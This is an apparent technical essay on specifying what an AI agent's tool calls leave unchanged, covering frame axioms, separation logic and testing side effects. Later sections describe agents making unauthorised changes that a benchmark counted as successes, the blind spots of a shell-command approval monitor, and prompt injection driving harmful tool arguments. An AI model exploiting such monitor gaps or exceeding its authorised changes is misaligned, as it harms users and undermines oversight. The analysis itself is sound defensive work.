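Suppose the tracker's developers write an axiom that an open ticket closes only through `close_ticket`, either directly or as a duplicate. A customer then connects the agent to another company's email tool, whose `tidy_inbox` command archives old conversations and closes any tickets attached to them. The axiom is now false, but anyone reasoning from it after a call to `tidy_inbox` will conclude that every open ticket is still open. The tracker's developers may not know about the email tool, whose makers may not know about the axiom.

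Software could rebuild the axioms each time someone adds a tool, by collecting the effects that all the tools declare. This would work only if the specification of `tidy_inbox` listed closing tickets as well as archiving. Otherwise, the rebuilt axiom would be as wrong as the old one.

Modifies clauses work better when new tools are added. The clause for `close_ticket` remains true when `tidy_inbox` arrives, because it covers only what `close_ticket` does. But a new kind of record can make the clause false, as with the satisfaction surveys. Explanation closure works better in that case, because the axiom about open tickets remains true and someone only has to write another one for surveys. Companies add both tools and kinds of record to the systems their agents use, so either sort of specification goes out of date unless someone maintains it.

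### Clauses that name a computed set

A modifies clause can contain an expression, such as t.duplicates, that refers to different sets of objects in different states. Kassios developed this idea as the theory of dynamic frames, and Banerjee and colleagues turned a version of it into region logic, a logic for proofs about programs.

The example is a tree of objects in which each object stores the size of its subtree. When a program adds an object c below b, the stored size changes in b and in every object above it. The clause covers all of these size fields with the expression ancestors(b)‘size, where ancestors(b) includes b itself.

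Suppose a caller knows that the size stored in another object, d, is 10. In region logic, the caller has to prove that d is not in ancestors(b) to conclude that its size is still 10. Showing that d and b are different names is not enough, because they may refer to the same object, and even if they do not, d may be higher up the same branch. *Footprint Logic for Object-Oriented Components (extended paper)* (de Boer, de Gouw and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that comparing the variables in a formula with those in the code is not enough to rule out interference when different expressions can refer to the same location.

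Kassios states the general principle as a theorem. If a call changes only locations in a set f, and the value of D depends only on locations in a set g that does not overlap f, then the call leaves the value of D unchanged. Whoever writes the procedure has to keep its changes within f but need not know about g or D. The caller has to show that f and g do not overlap.

In the tracker, f is the set of status fields of T1 and its duplicates. If T3 is not a duplicate of T1, it stays open, because whether it is open depends only on its own status. If the counter is computed from the tickets, its value depends on every ticket's status, including those in f, so the theorem does not guarantee that the counter stays the same.

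An earlier call can change which objects the expression refers to. In the example from Banerjee and colleagues, a program adds c below b and then d below c. The second call changes b's size too, because the first call made b an ancestor of c. Programmers can limit such surprises with a pattern that Dafny's *Specifications* describes. Each object has a set called Repr containing the objects that make it up, and a method with the clause "modifies Repr" may add only newly created objects to that set, so two objects' sets that did not overlap before the call will not overlap after it.

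A ticket tracker has no such restriction, since anyone can link two existing tickets. If a colleague links T3 to T1 after the agent has read T1's list of duplicates, T3 will also close when the agent closes T1. The clause is still true, because t.duplicates included T3 when the agent made the call. The agent expected T3 to stay open because it was relying on an older list.

Precise clauses take a lot of work. To define the ancestors in their tree, Banerjee and colleagues give each object an extra field recording its descendants. The field is used only in the proof, but the programmer must still write code to keep it up to date. *A First-Order Logic with Frames* (2019) warns that explicit frame annotations can become "verbose and tedious".

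Some researchers have therefore tried to produce the clauses automatically. Meyer (2015), in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, infers them from the postconditions and separately computes what the program changes. *AutoFrame* (2018) derives frame conditions directly from source code. Neither method can examine a remote service's code when the tool's builder has only the documentation. Dafny allows a method whose body is in other software, but it then assumes the postcondition without proof and has no code to check the modifies clause against.

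## When does separation logic's frame rule hold for an agent's tools?

A modifies clause lists what a procedure may change, but the caller still has to show that the fact they care about doesn't depend on anything in the list. Separation logic builds this step into its formulas. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn, Samin Ishtiaq and Hongseok Yang developed it around 2000 for programs that reach their data through memory addresses. Its frame rule lets someone specify only the memory a command uses and conclude that all other memory stays the same. The rule depends on two properties of the programming language, and some ordinary agent tools lack one of them.

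### The rule of constancy

An older rule served the same purpose. The rule of constancy adds a fact R to both sides of a triple:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∧ R} C {Q ∧ R}

The rule applies only if C does not assign to any variable that R mentions. In *Separation Logic*, Reynolds (2002) describes this rule as vital for scaling up proofs, because a person can specify a command in terms of the few variables it uses and add facts about the others when a proof needs them.

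The rule works for plain variables but fails for memory that a program reaches through addresses. Suppose the variables x and y each contain an address, and the command [x] := 4 writes 4 into the memory cell at address x. This triple is true:

{cell x holds some value} [x] := 4 {cell x holds 4}

Adding "cell y holds 3" to both sides gives:

{cell x holds some value ∧ cell y holds 3} [x] := 4 {cell x holds 4 ∧ cell y holds 3}

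The rule permits this step because the command changes a cell's contents and assigns nothing to x or y. But if x and y contain the same address, they both point to one cell, which now holds 4. Reynolds uses this example to show that aliasing makes the rule unsound.

The ticket tracker has the same problem, because OPS-7 is another name for T1. Adding "OPS-7 is open" to both sides of the triple for `close_ticket(T1)` makes the triple false, even though the call does not mention OPS-7.

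Adding x ≠ y to the precondition excludes aliasing, but a proof can need many such conditions. Reynolds considers a short program that reverses a linked list in place. A proof in ordinary Hoare logic must include the condition that the reversed part of the list and the remaining part share no cells. If the program also has another list that should stay unchanged, the proof must include the further condition that this list shares no cells with either part.

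### Separating conjunction and the frame rule

The formulas of separation logic describe a heap, which is a finite collection of memory cells, each with an address and a value. Three kinds of formula matter here:

- emp means that the heap has no cells.
- x ↦ 3, read "x points to 3", means that the heap consists of exactly one cell, which is at address x and holds 3. If the value does not matter, one writes x ↦ −.
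- P ∗ Q, the separating conjunction, means that the heap can be divided into two parts with no cell in common, so that P is true of one part and Q of the other.

The formula x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 3 describes a heap with two cells, and it implies that x and y are different addresses. No heap satisfies x ↦ 3 ∗ x ↦ 3, because the same cell would have to be in both parts. With the ordinary "and", x ↦ 3 ∧ x ↦ 3 means the same as x ↦ 3. Adding an empty part makes no difference, so P ∗ emp means the same as P.

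In the proof about reversing a list, joining the descriptions of the lists with ∗ makes both extra formulas unnecessary.

O'Hearn's frame rule replaces "and" in the rule of constancy with the separating conjunction:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

R is the frame. Applied to the earlier example, the rule gives:

{x ↦ − ∗ y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 ∗ y ↦ 3}

This is true, because the new precondition excludes the case in which x and y are the same address.

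The frame rule keeps the old side condition that C must not assign to a variable that occurs in R. The condition is still necessary because ∗ divides memory cells, not variables. Suppose a tracker stores the selected ticket in a variable, current, and R is "the current ticket is open". A call that selects a different ticket changes no tickets but can make R false.

O'Hearn (2012), in *A Primer on Separation Logic (and Automatic Program Verification and Analysis)*, shows what the rule saves with a procedure that deletes a binary tree. The procedure calls itself on the left subtree, calls itself again on the right subtree, and then frees the root. Its whole specification is:

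{tree(p)} DispTree(p) {emp}

Before the second call, the proof must establish that the first call left the right subtree intact. The frame rule establishes this, with the root and the right subtree as R. In traditional Hoare logic, a first attempt at the specification states only that every cell in the tree has been freed afterwards. This allows the first call to have damaged the right subtree, so the proof can't continue. To fix the specification, O'Hearn has to add that cells outside the tree keep their contents and that unused addresses stay unused. He points out that these additions are frame axioms, as in AI.

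Reynolds reports a result by Yang that the frame rule is also complete in a certain sense. If all we know about a command is that one particular triple is true of it, then every other triple that follows can be derived with the frame rule and three standard rules of Hoare logic.

### Why a triple excludes unlisted changes

In ordinary Hoare logic, a tool that closes every ticket satisfies the triple for closing T1. Separation logic avoids this by giving triples a stricter meaning. A triple {P} C {Q} is true only if C never faults when started in a state where P holds. In the basic version of the logic, a fault is an attempt to use a memory cell that is not in the heap.

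O'Hearn explains the consequence with a command C about which we know only this:

{10 ↦ −} C {10 ↦ 25}

The precondition is true of a heap whose only cell is number 10. If C used cell 11, it would fault on that heap, and the triple would be false. So the triple implies that C does not use cell 11, even though cell 11 does not appear in it. If we run C on a heap that also contains cell 11, that cell should stay the same.

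According to Reynolds's *An Introduction to Separation Logic* (2009), a valid precondition covers every cell in a command's footprint except those the command allocates. Those cells did not exist when the command started.

The restriction covers reading as well as writing. It also covers temporary changes, which some modifies clauses permit. A tool that closed T3 and reopened it before returning would therefore need T3 in its precondition.

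A real ticket tracker does not crash when a call for T1 also changes T2, but O'Hearn notes that a fault need not be a memory error. We can say that a command owns the cells its precondition describes, and count any use of other cells as a fault. For an agent's tools, these faults might exist only in a mathematical model of the tool, or software around the tool might reject any call that uses undeclared records.

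### Two properties that make the rule sound

The argument about cell 11 depends on C behaving the same way on a larger heap as on a small one. O'Hearn describes a command that doesn't. It counts the cells in the heap. If there is exactly one, it sets that cell to 25, and otherwise it sets every cell to 50. The triple {10 ↦ −} C {10 ↦ 25} is true of this command, because its precondition describes a heap with one cell. If cell 11 also exists and holds 4, the frame rule implies that it still holds 4 afterwards, but the command sets it to 50.

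O'Hearn adds that nobody could write this program in C. But such a tool would be easy to write for a ticket tracker, which can count its tickets and act differently when there are several.

Two properties rule out such commands. Below, σ₀ and σ₁ are states whose heaps share no cells, and σ₀ · σ₁ is their combination. Jensen (2014), in *Techniques for model construction in separation logic*, states the properties roughly as follows.

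- Safety monotonicity: if C cannot fault on σ₀, then C cannot fault on σ₀ · σ₁.
- The frame property: if C cannot fault on σ₀, and a run of C on σ₀ · σ₁ ends in σ′, then some run of C on σ₀ ends in a state σ₀′ such that σ′ = σ₀′ · σ₁.

The first property is that adding cells to the heap never makes a safe command unsafe. The second is that any run on the larger heap matches a possible run on the smaller one and leaves the extra cells unchanged.

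To prove the frame rule, suppose {P} C {Q} is true and the starting state satisfies P ∗ R. We can divide the state into σ₀, which satisfies P, and σ₁, which satisfies R. Because the triple is true, C cannot fault on σ₀, so by safety monotonicity it cannot fault on the whole state. If C finishes, the frame property implies that the final state is σ₀′ · σ₁, where σ₀′ is a possible result of running C on σ₀ alone. By the triple, σ₀′ satisfies Q. C has not changed the cells of σ₁ or, by the side condition, the variables in R, so σ₁ still satisfies R. The final state therefore satisfies Q ∗ R.

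Jensen calls the two properties surprisingly sensitive to features of the programming language. Safety monotonicity fails if a program can test whether a memory cell exists. For example, a program that crashes if cell 11 exists, and does nothing otherwise, is safe on the empty heap but unsafe on a larger heap that contains cell 11.

The frame property fails if the language picks addresses for new memory by a fixed rule, such as always taking the lowest free address. Under that rule, a new cell on an empty heap always gets address 1. If cell 1 is already in use, the new cell gets address 2, which can't happen on the empty heap. Reynolds's language avoids the problem by allowing any free address, so a new cell on the empty heap could also get address 2.

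Most agent tools can ask whether a record exists, and many services number new records in order.

### The lenient dispose

A small change to one command can break the frame rule. In Reynolds's language, dispose x frees the cell at address x and faults if there is no such cell. Teaching slides also titled *Separation Logic*, adapted from a course by Reynolds, present a variant in which dispose does nothing when the cell is missing.

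This triple then becomes true:

{emp} dispose x {emp}

The heap is empty at the start, the command finds nothing to free, and the heap is still empty at the end. Now take x ↦ 3 as the frame. Since emp ∗ x ↦ 3 means the same as x ↦ 3, the frame rule gives:

{x ↦ 3} dispose x {x ↦ 3}

This implies that the cell still exists after the command runs, but the command frees it. The lenient command never faults, so safety monotonicity holds. The frame property fails because the command changes nothing on the empty heap but removes one of the extra cells on the larger heap.

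Tool designers often deliberately let the deletion of a missing file succeed. If a network error hides the result of a deletion, an agent can then safely send the request again. The table shows this tool and two others with the same fault. Each has a triple that is true when the folder or tracker is empty, but adding a frame to that triple gives a false conclusion.

| Call | Triple that is true with nothing there | Frame | Conclusion from the frame rule | Actual result |
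|---|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_if_exists(f)` | {emp} … {emp} | f ↦ "draft" | file f still contains "draft" | file f is gone |
| `write_file(f, "new")`, which creates or overwrites | {emp} … {f ↦ "new"} | f ↦ "old" | f ↦ "new" ∗ f ↦ "old", which is impossible | file f contains "new" |
| `n := count_tickets()` | {emp} … {n = 0 ∧ emp} | T1 ↦ open | n is 0 and T1 is open | n is 1 and T1 is open |

For the overwriting tool, no state satisfies the framed triple's postcondition, so the triple implies that the call never finishes. Memory allocation avoids this problem because the language picks an unused address, whereas the agent picks the file name for `write_file` and may pick one that is already taken.

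The counting tool changes no tickets, so an empty modifies clause would be correct for it. The frame rule still fails, because the tool's count depends on tickets that the precondition does not mention. A search tool has the same problem, since adding a document can make "no results" false. Such tools need a precondition that covers every record, even though they change none.

### Owning an absence

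In these examples, emp can mean either that the file does not exist or that the call does not use the file. `delete_if_exists(f)` satisfies the first triple in the table because the file does not exist, but the frame rule then treats emp as meaning that the call does not use the file.

The repair is to make the absence of a file a value that a precondition can describe. Let f ↦ absent mean that the call owns the name f and that no file has this name. Let f ↦ − mean that the call owns the name, whether or not there is a file. The two file tools then have these specifications:

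{f ↦ −} delete_if_exists(f) {f ↦ absent}

{f ↦ −} write_file(f, "new") {f ↦ "new"}

The triple {emp} delete_if_exists(f) {emp} is no longer true, because the call uses the name f without owning it, which counts as a fault. If we add f ↦ "draft" as a frame, the precondition becomes f ↦ − ∗ f ↦ "draft", which no state satisfies because nothing can own the same name twice. The frame rule therefore no longer yields the false conclusion. A frame about a different file, g, still works.

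For `count_tickets`, owning the existing tickets is not enough, since a new ticket would also change the result. One solution is to represent the list of tickets as a separate item, index ↦ S, where S is the set of all tickets in the tracker:

{index ↦ S} n := count_tickets() {index ↦ S ∧ n = |S|}

Any call that creates or deletes a ticket must then own the index too. Two calls that create unrelated tickets no longer have disjoint footprints, because both change the index. This overlap is correct, since each call affects the other's count, and a specification that treated them as independent would be wrong whenever someone counted the tickets.

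Tools that number records in order allow a lighter repair. In an empty tracker, `create_ticket()` might return T1, but in a tracker that already has T1, T2 and T3 it returns T4. A specification that promises T1 is true in the empty tracker and false after framing. It is enough to promise less:

{emp} t := create_ticket() {t ↦ open}

Here t is whichever ticket the tool creates. If we add T1 ↦ open as a frame, we can conclude that T1 is still open and that t is a different ticket. Both conclusions are true as long as creating a ticket has no other effects. The tool still lacks the frame property, because it can never return T4 in an empty tracker, but this specification doesn't depend on which ticket the tool returns.

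Jensen notes that a logic can have the frame rule without the frame property. One way is to accept {P} C {Q} as true only if {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R} is true, in the older sense, for every R. The frame rule then holds by definition. Under this stricter definition, the triple for the lenient dispose fails because R can be x ↦ 3. The definition also suits tools whose inner workings cannot be changed. Whoever writes the specification then has to show that no other state can interfere with the call, and running the tool in an empty test workspace does not show this.

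A model of a tool can also differ from the tool itself. Jensen observes that researchers often define how commands behave when parts of memory are missing, even for machines on which all memory is always present. They then rely on a formal or informal argument that anything they prove in the model is also true of the real machine. Anyone who builds a tool on top of someone else's service needs the same kind of argument.

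### What `close_ticket` has to own

To apply the frame rule to the ticket tracker, one first has to decide what counts as an address. The obvious choice is the key that people type, such as T1 or OPS-7. But T1 and OPS-7 are different pieces of text, so the model would accept this formula:

T1.status ↦ open ∗ OPS-7.status ↦ open

The formula describes two separate tickets, so the frame rule would imply that OPS-7 stays open when T1 closes. But separating conjunction only requires the two addresses in the model to be different. If the tracker gives one record two keys, the model has to use an address that identifies the record itself, such as an internal number. Both keys then lead to the same address, and no state satisfies the formula. The table that links keys to records is also part of the state, because moving a ticket to another project can change it.

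From here on, T1, T2 and T3 stand for the records. A hopeful specification would be:

{T1.status ↦ open} close_ticket(T1) {T1.status ↦ closed}

This triple is false of the real tool, because the call also reads T1's list of duplicates, which the precondition does not own. A developer could easily come to believe it after testing on a tracker with a single ticket, where the call only closes T1. Adding T2.status ↦ open as a frame then gives the false conclusion that T2 stays open. This is the same mistake as with the lenient dispose. The tool silently does nothing about duplicates when there are none, so the precondition has to own the absence of a duplicate.

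A fuller specification looks like this, where W is the set of people watching T1 and M is the list of emails already sent:

```
{ T1.status ↦ open  ∗  T1.duplicates ↦ {T2}  ∗  T1.watchers ↦ W
  ∗  T2.status ↦ open  ∗  T2.duplicates ↦ {}
  ∗  counter ↦ n  ∗  outbox ↦ M }

close_ticket(T1)

{ T1.status ↦ closed  ∗  T1.duplicates ↦ {T2}  ∗  T1.watchers ↦ W
  ∗  T2.status ↦ closed  ∗  T2.duplicates ↦ {}
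  ∗  counter ↦ n − 2  ∗  outbox ↦ M plus one email to each person in W }
```

The precondition includes T2's own duplicates in case the tracker follows chains of links. If the call also reads the notification settings, those belong in the precondition too.

If this triple is true of the tool, we can add T3.status ↦ open as a frame and conclude that the call leaves T3 open. The agent does not need to know anything else about T3, or anything about the other tickets in the tracker. But it needs to know that the starting state satisfies the whole precondition. T3 must be a different record from T1 and T2, T2 must be the only duplicate of T1, and T2 must have no duplicates, so an agent that has read only T1's title and status cannot draw this conclusion.

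If a colleague links T3 to T1 just before the call, the precondition is false and the specification guarantees nothing about the call. A general version would let T1.duplicates be any set D and include the status of every ticket in D in its precondition. The frame rule would then apply to T3's status only if T3 is not in D.

The frame rule also doesn't guarantee that state described in the precondition stays unchanged. The call reads T1's list of watchers without changing it, so the specification must repeat T1.watchers ↦ W in the postcondition. Reynolds shows how easily a specification can omit a necessary condition, using a procedure that copies a data structure whose two halves may share memory. The natural specification requires that the input still represent the same value afterwards and that there be a separate copy. But when the procedure copies the left half, this specification would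 allow it to rearrange the cells in that half, including any that the right half also uses. The frame rule cannot protect the right half, because the halves overlap. Reynolds repairs the specification by adding that every property of the original memory remains true.

The specification above treats the counter as a stored number that the call owns. If the tracker instead computes the number from the tickets, the counter has no separate state, so any assertion about its value requires owning every ticket's status. In either case, "the counter shows three" cannot be part of the frame.

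The conclusion about T3 also concerns only what the call does. A colleague could close T3 by hand while the call is running, so we can conclude that T3 is open when the call returns only if we know that nobody else is allowed to change it in the meantime.

### Sub-agents working in parallel

Many agent systems divide a task among sub-agents that run at the same time. Separation logic has a rule for programs of this kind, where C₁ ∥ C₂ means that C₁ and C₂ run in parallel:

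from {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}, infer {P₁ ∗ P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂}

Again, a side condition forbids either program from assigning to a variable that the other program or its specification uses. The rule works because each program stays within the state it owns, and the two parts of the state do not overlap. Neither program can read or change the other's state, so the order of their steps makes no difference. One can therefore check each sub-agent separately, without considering all the ways their calls might interleave.

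Suppose one sub-agent changes the title of T1 and another changes the title of T3. If changing a title has no other effects, the footprints are disjoint and the rule applies. Now suppose the first closes T1 and the second closes T3. Both calls change the counter and the outbox. P₁ ∗ P₂ would have to contain the counter twice, so no state satisfies it, and the rule gives no useful conclusion.

The overlap can cause an error. Say the counter shows 3 and both calls read it at the same moment. The first call closes T1 and T2 and writes 1. The second closes T3 and writes 2. All three tickets are now closed, but the counter shows 1 or 2 instead of 0, depending on which call wrote last.

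The lecture slides *Concurrent Separation Logic* give a rule for state that several programs share. The programs agree to use the shared resource r only inside a protected block, written "with r when B do C", which one program at a time can enter and only when condition B is true. A formula RI describes the resource whenever nobody is using it. The rule is:

from {(P ∗ RI) ∧ B} C {Q ∗ RI}, infer {P} with r when B do C {Q}

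Inside the block, the program owns the resource as well as its own state. It must make RI true again before it leaves.

For the tracker, RI could be counter ↦ −, meaning that the counter exists and holds some number. Each sub-agent would take the counter, lower it and give it back. The two updates could no longer overlap, so the counter would end at zero. But because RI does not specify the number, the proof would show only that each sub-agent's own tickets are closed. Proving that the counter ends at zero would require an RI that relates the counter to the tickets.

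According to the slides, an unclear RI can make the rule unsound. One of their examples is a formula that is satisfied if the resource is either cell 10 or cell 42, which leaves open which cell the resource includes. An instruction such as "one of these two tickets is reserved for the group" would be unclear in the same way.

Sub-agents may also share things that do not look like data, such as a spending limit or a number of requests per minute. Each is a counter that every call lowers. Sub-agents with different tickets, files and mailboxes are still not independent if one can use up a limit the other also relies on.

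The essay *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) sets out an agenda for applying programming-language research to the reliability of agents. It proposes separation logic as a suitable way to specify that sub-agents started in disjoint scopes do not share resources. This proposal appears in a table of example specifications, each marked by how established it is. Checking a tool's preconditions and postconditions is marked as typical of existing work. The entry on disjoint sub-agents is marked as somewhere between a natural extension that Barke and Murali did not find in that form in related work and their own speculation.

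Elsewhere, Barke and Murali describe a problem that such a method would have to solve. An agent acquires a resource and then hands part of the work to a sub-agent. A rule forbids acquiring a resource twice without releasing it in between. A log of the run could record the parent's release either before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes. Only one of these logs satisfies the rule, although the agents did the same things in both cases.

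In separation logic, one would have to settle this in the specification. The precondition for starting the sub-agent would include the resource, and the parent would not own it again until the sub-agent finished. That works if the parent can hand over the resource as a unit. Barke and Murali also mention sub-agents that refactor related functions in one code repository and may modify it in different orders. If two sub-agents need to change the same function, their footprints overlap, and they have to take turns or divide the work differently.

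## Why is it harder to establish what a call left alone than what it did?

Even with a complete specification for `close_ticket`, including the duplicates, the counter and the emails, someone still has to check that the tool's behavior matches it. They can confirm that T1 closed by looking at T1. Confirming that the call changed nothing outside the specification is harder for several reasons. Some only add work, but others make confirmation impossible for certain tools.

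### One reading against many

Let L be the set of items that the specification allows to change. With a prime marking a value after the call, the claim about the effect and the claim about the frame are:

status′(T1) = closed

value′(x) = value(x), for every item x not in L

Confirming the effect claim takes one reading of one item, but confirming the frame claim takes a reading of every item outside L both before and after the call. A single changed item outside L is enough to refute the frame claim.

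Checking what was left unchanged in a database may take little time. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) compared the whole database before and after each run of an agent on simulated business software. One full export of 18 tables and 10,633 rows took 0.3 seconds.

Checks that cover only the goal miss changes elsewhere. In one of Khurdi's tasks, the agent was asked to reopen an incident and to advance a change request that lacked the required approval. The correct behaviour was to do only the first. The underlying benchmark checked whether the incident was open again and whether the change request still had its old status. In Khurdi's comparison, 58 runs had unauthorised changes. In 21 of these, the agent left the status alone but changed something else, and the benchmark scored all 21 as successes.

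Timing also makes it harder to establish what a call left alone. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checking each call's postcondition with a separate read, which can return true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is necessary because some systems take a while to show an update. A program can stop reading T1 once it shows as closed, but no reading of T3 can establish that it stays open, because a queued job could close it a minute later. The claim needs a deadline, such as "T3 was still open five minutes after the call".

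### A list of everything that could change

"Every item" must also refer to a definite set of items. In separation logic, that set is the cells of the heap, so O'Hearn's principle that "the value of any other cell will automatically remain unchanged" has a definite meaning.

The ticket tracker's database provides a similar list in its tables and rows. But closing T1 also sent an email to someone at another company. A filter there may forward the email, or the recipient may read it and cancel an order. Nobody has a list that covers the tracker's rows, that person's inbox and the other company's orders, and the tool's builder has no permission to read most of them. So no one can check the claim that nothing else changed, however much time they have.

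Benchmark builders can avoid this problem by supplying the whole environment. *Agent-Diff* (2026) tests agents on replicas of services such as Slack and Google Calendar, and computes a state diff over the tables that hold each service's records. The real Slack may also send a notification to someone's phone, which those tables don't record.

The boundary also appears in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which presents a system for approving a coding agent's shell commands. The system runs each command in an isolated container, gives a language model a report of the effects, and rolls the command back if the model rejects it. The rollback restores only the container's file system, so it cannot undo network requests or writes to remote services that the command made before the model reviewed it.

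A list can be incomplete even for a single database. Khurdi found that the software for running queries silently added a limit of 100 rows to any query without one. A snapshot made with such queries would omit all but 100 rows of each larger table, and comparing two snapshots would miss any changes the agent made to the omitted rows. Khurdi's export therefore sets a large explicit limit and stops with an error if any table reaches it.

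### Tools that run arbitrary commands

The code of `close_ticket` is fixed, so its footprint varies only with the ticket and the contents of the tracker. A shell tool can run any program the agent specifies. Without further restrictions, the only footprint that safely covers every call is everything the agent's account can read or write.

Suppose that a command can be any program in a general-purpose language, with no bound on time or memory, and that it can write to at least one file outside a given set, W. Whether it will ever write outside W is then undecidable, so no checker that reads commands before they run can always stop with the correct answer.

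The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program M will ever finish on a given input w. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this for all programs and inputs. From M and w, one can build this command:

1. Simulate M on input w, without writing outside W.
2. If the simulation finishes, write one byte outside W.

The command writes outside W if and only if M halts on w. A checker that was right about every command would therefore solve the halting problem.

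The difficulty would remain even with unlimited time for checking. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that running a program will eventually reveal a forbidden action if it performs one, but no procedure can eventually confirm every program that never performs one without also wrongly confirming some that do. One example program searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

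These results concern the worst case. Many commands are easy to judge, and a cautious checker can reject any it cannot analyse. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that when a policy is undecidable and every output is possible, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. They add that this sets no lower limit on the average error rate in practice. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were adversarial rather than typical.

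Several restricted cases escape the result:

- **A tool with fixed code.** A developer can prove a modifies clause for it once, and the proof then covers every argument. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but many individual programs have such proofs.
- **A time limit.** If a command may run for only T steps, one can run it in an exact copy of its environment and see what it writes. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs, so prediction cannot always be much faster than running the command.
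- **A call that states its own change.** *Shall We Approve?* contrasts shell commands with file edits, where the call itself contains the change. The edited file may still do something harmful when a later command runs it.
- **A monitor that can stop each action.** Software that intercepts every write can compare its destination with W and block it if necessary, so it doesn't have to predict anything. It must first resolve aliases such as symbolic links. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a given set of actions if it observes every action and can stop each one. They build on Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, who characterised the security policies that monitors can enforce.

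The theorem is about predicting what arbitrary commands will do. Once a particular command has finished, comparing the files outside W before and after shows whether their contents differ.

### What counts as unchanged

Even with complete snapshots from before and after a call, someone has to decide which differences matter. Almost any call to a server adds a line to a log, and many also refresh a cache, update a "last used" time or reduce the number of requests the account has left. Even a search tool would therefore violate a frame condition that required every byte to stay the same, while a condition that required only the number of tickets to stay the same would allow a call to replace the text of every ticket.

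We can write the choice of which parts of the state matter as a function v that keeps those parts and discards the rest. A call then leaves the state "unchanged" if v(state before) = v(state after). A frame condition, which specifies what a call leaves unchanged, has no definite meaning until someone has chosen v.

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) describes a check that was too strict. A banking extension of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, compared the final database with a reference. The database included a log of tool calls, so an agent that made one extra valid lookup could fail even though every business record was correct. The maintainers later removed this penalty. Xiao and Cai replayed one task's reference actions and then looked up the customer's accounts. This run failed the old check and passed the new one. Runs that left out the required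 account opening, or opened an account nobody had requested, failed both checks.

Khurdi ran the same actions in the same order on five fresh copies of the database to decide what the comparison should ignore. The only columns that differed between the copies were timestamps from the system clock, so the comparison ignores those columns.

This method identifies values that vary even when the agent's actions are the same, but some of these values may matter. Suppose the tracker calculates a deadline for replying to T3 from the current time. The deadline would differ between identical runs, so the method would put it on the list of columns to ignore. A call that wrongly postponed the deadline by a week would then appear to have left T3 unchanged.

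The list of permitted changes can cause similar errors. Khurdi warns that a list that is too narrow produces false reports of damage, while one that is too broad hides real damage. An entry can also produce a false report if it identifies records by a field the agent is meant to change. For example, an entry might permit changes to "tickets assigned to Ana whose status is open". If the comparison applies that entry to the final state, a ticket the agent closed as instructed no longer matches, and the comparison reports the closure as damage. Khurdi's rule is to identify records only by fields that cannot change, such as an internal number.

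No single standard for what counts as unchanged suits every user of the same store. A support manager can ignore the request quota, but another agent that needs the last request of the day cannot. The log may matter most to an auditor.

### What clean tests show

Where nobody can prove a frame condition, the usual substitute is testing. Suppose a tester makes n independent calls and finds no side effects. If each call has a side effect with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

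(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this bound for small drug trials in which no patient has had an adverse reaction. The approximation 3/n is poor for small samples. With n = 5, it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%.

After 300 clean calls, the upper bound on the side-effect rate is about 1%. The tool may have no side effects, but the test doesn't rule out one in every hundred calls. An agent may make dozens of calls in one run. At 1% per call, the chance of at least one side effect in 50 independent calls is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

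| Clean calls in testing | 95% upper bound on the rate per call | Chance of at least one side effect in 50 calls at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 4.9% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

A call counts as clean only if the tester would have noticed a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no adverse events. If a test detects only half of all side effects, the upper bound on their rate after n clean calls doubles to about 6/n. If the tester never checks outgoing mail, even a million calls that seem clean put no bound on the rate of unwanted emails.

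Khurdi's experiments show how easily a short test of an agent can miss damage. They measure damage per run, and the damage comes from the agent's choice of calls rather than from a faulty tool. Across nine models and 20 tasks, no model damaged the database in every run of a task. Among 13 model-task pairs that did produce damage, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. The most capable model in the study caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, a tester would need about 18 runs to have more than a 95% chance of seeing any damage.

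The calculation also assumes that future calls resemble the tested ones. This is reasonable for a machine that repeats the same operation under steady conditions, but there are several reasons to doubt it for an agent's tools.

A tool call's effects depend on its arguments, which the agent chooses. If none of the 300 tickets in a test had a duplicate, the test provides no evidence about tickets that do. During an outage, hundreds of customers may report the same fault, and staff may link all their tickets together. The rate of side effects then rises sharply, even though the tool has not changed.

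Calls within a run are not independent either. Each acts on the state that earlier calls left, and all of them may share a setting. If one project in a hundred has email notifications switched on, an agent that makes 50 calls in a single project has a 1% chance of sending unwanted emails, rather than the 39% it would have if the calls were independent, but it may send them on all 50 calls. For the same reason, 300 test calls in one project are closer to one independent test of the notification setting than to 300. Khurdi kept its runs independent by creating a fresh database for each one, but a company cannot do that with its working records.

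A customer's message or a web page may contain instructions meant to make the agent call a tool with harmful arguments. An attacker who finds one such argument can use it repeatedly, however rare it is in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues recommend stating any tolerated error rate together with the expected use and the kind of adversary it covers.

Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage fairly frequent, for example by including customers with similar names, and so does not claim that the results show how often damage would occur in real use.

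### Claims about one listed store

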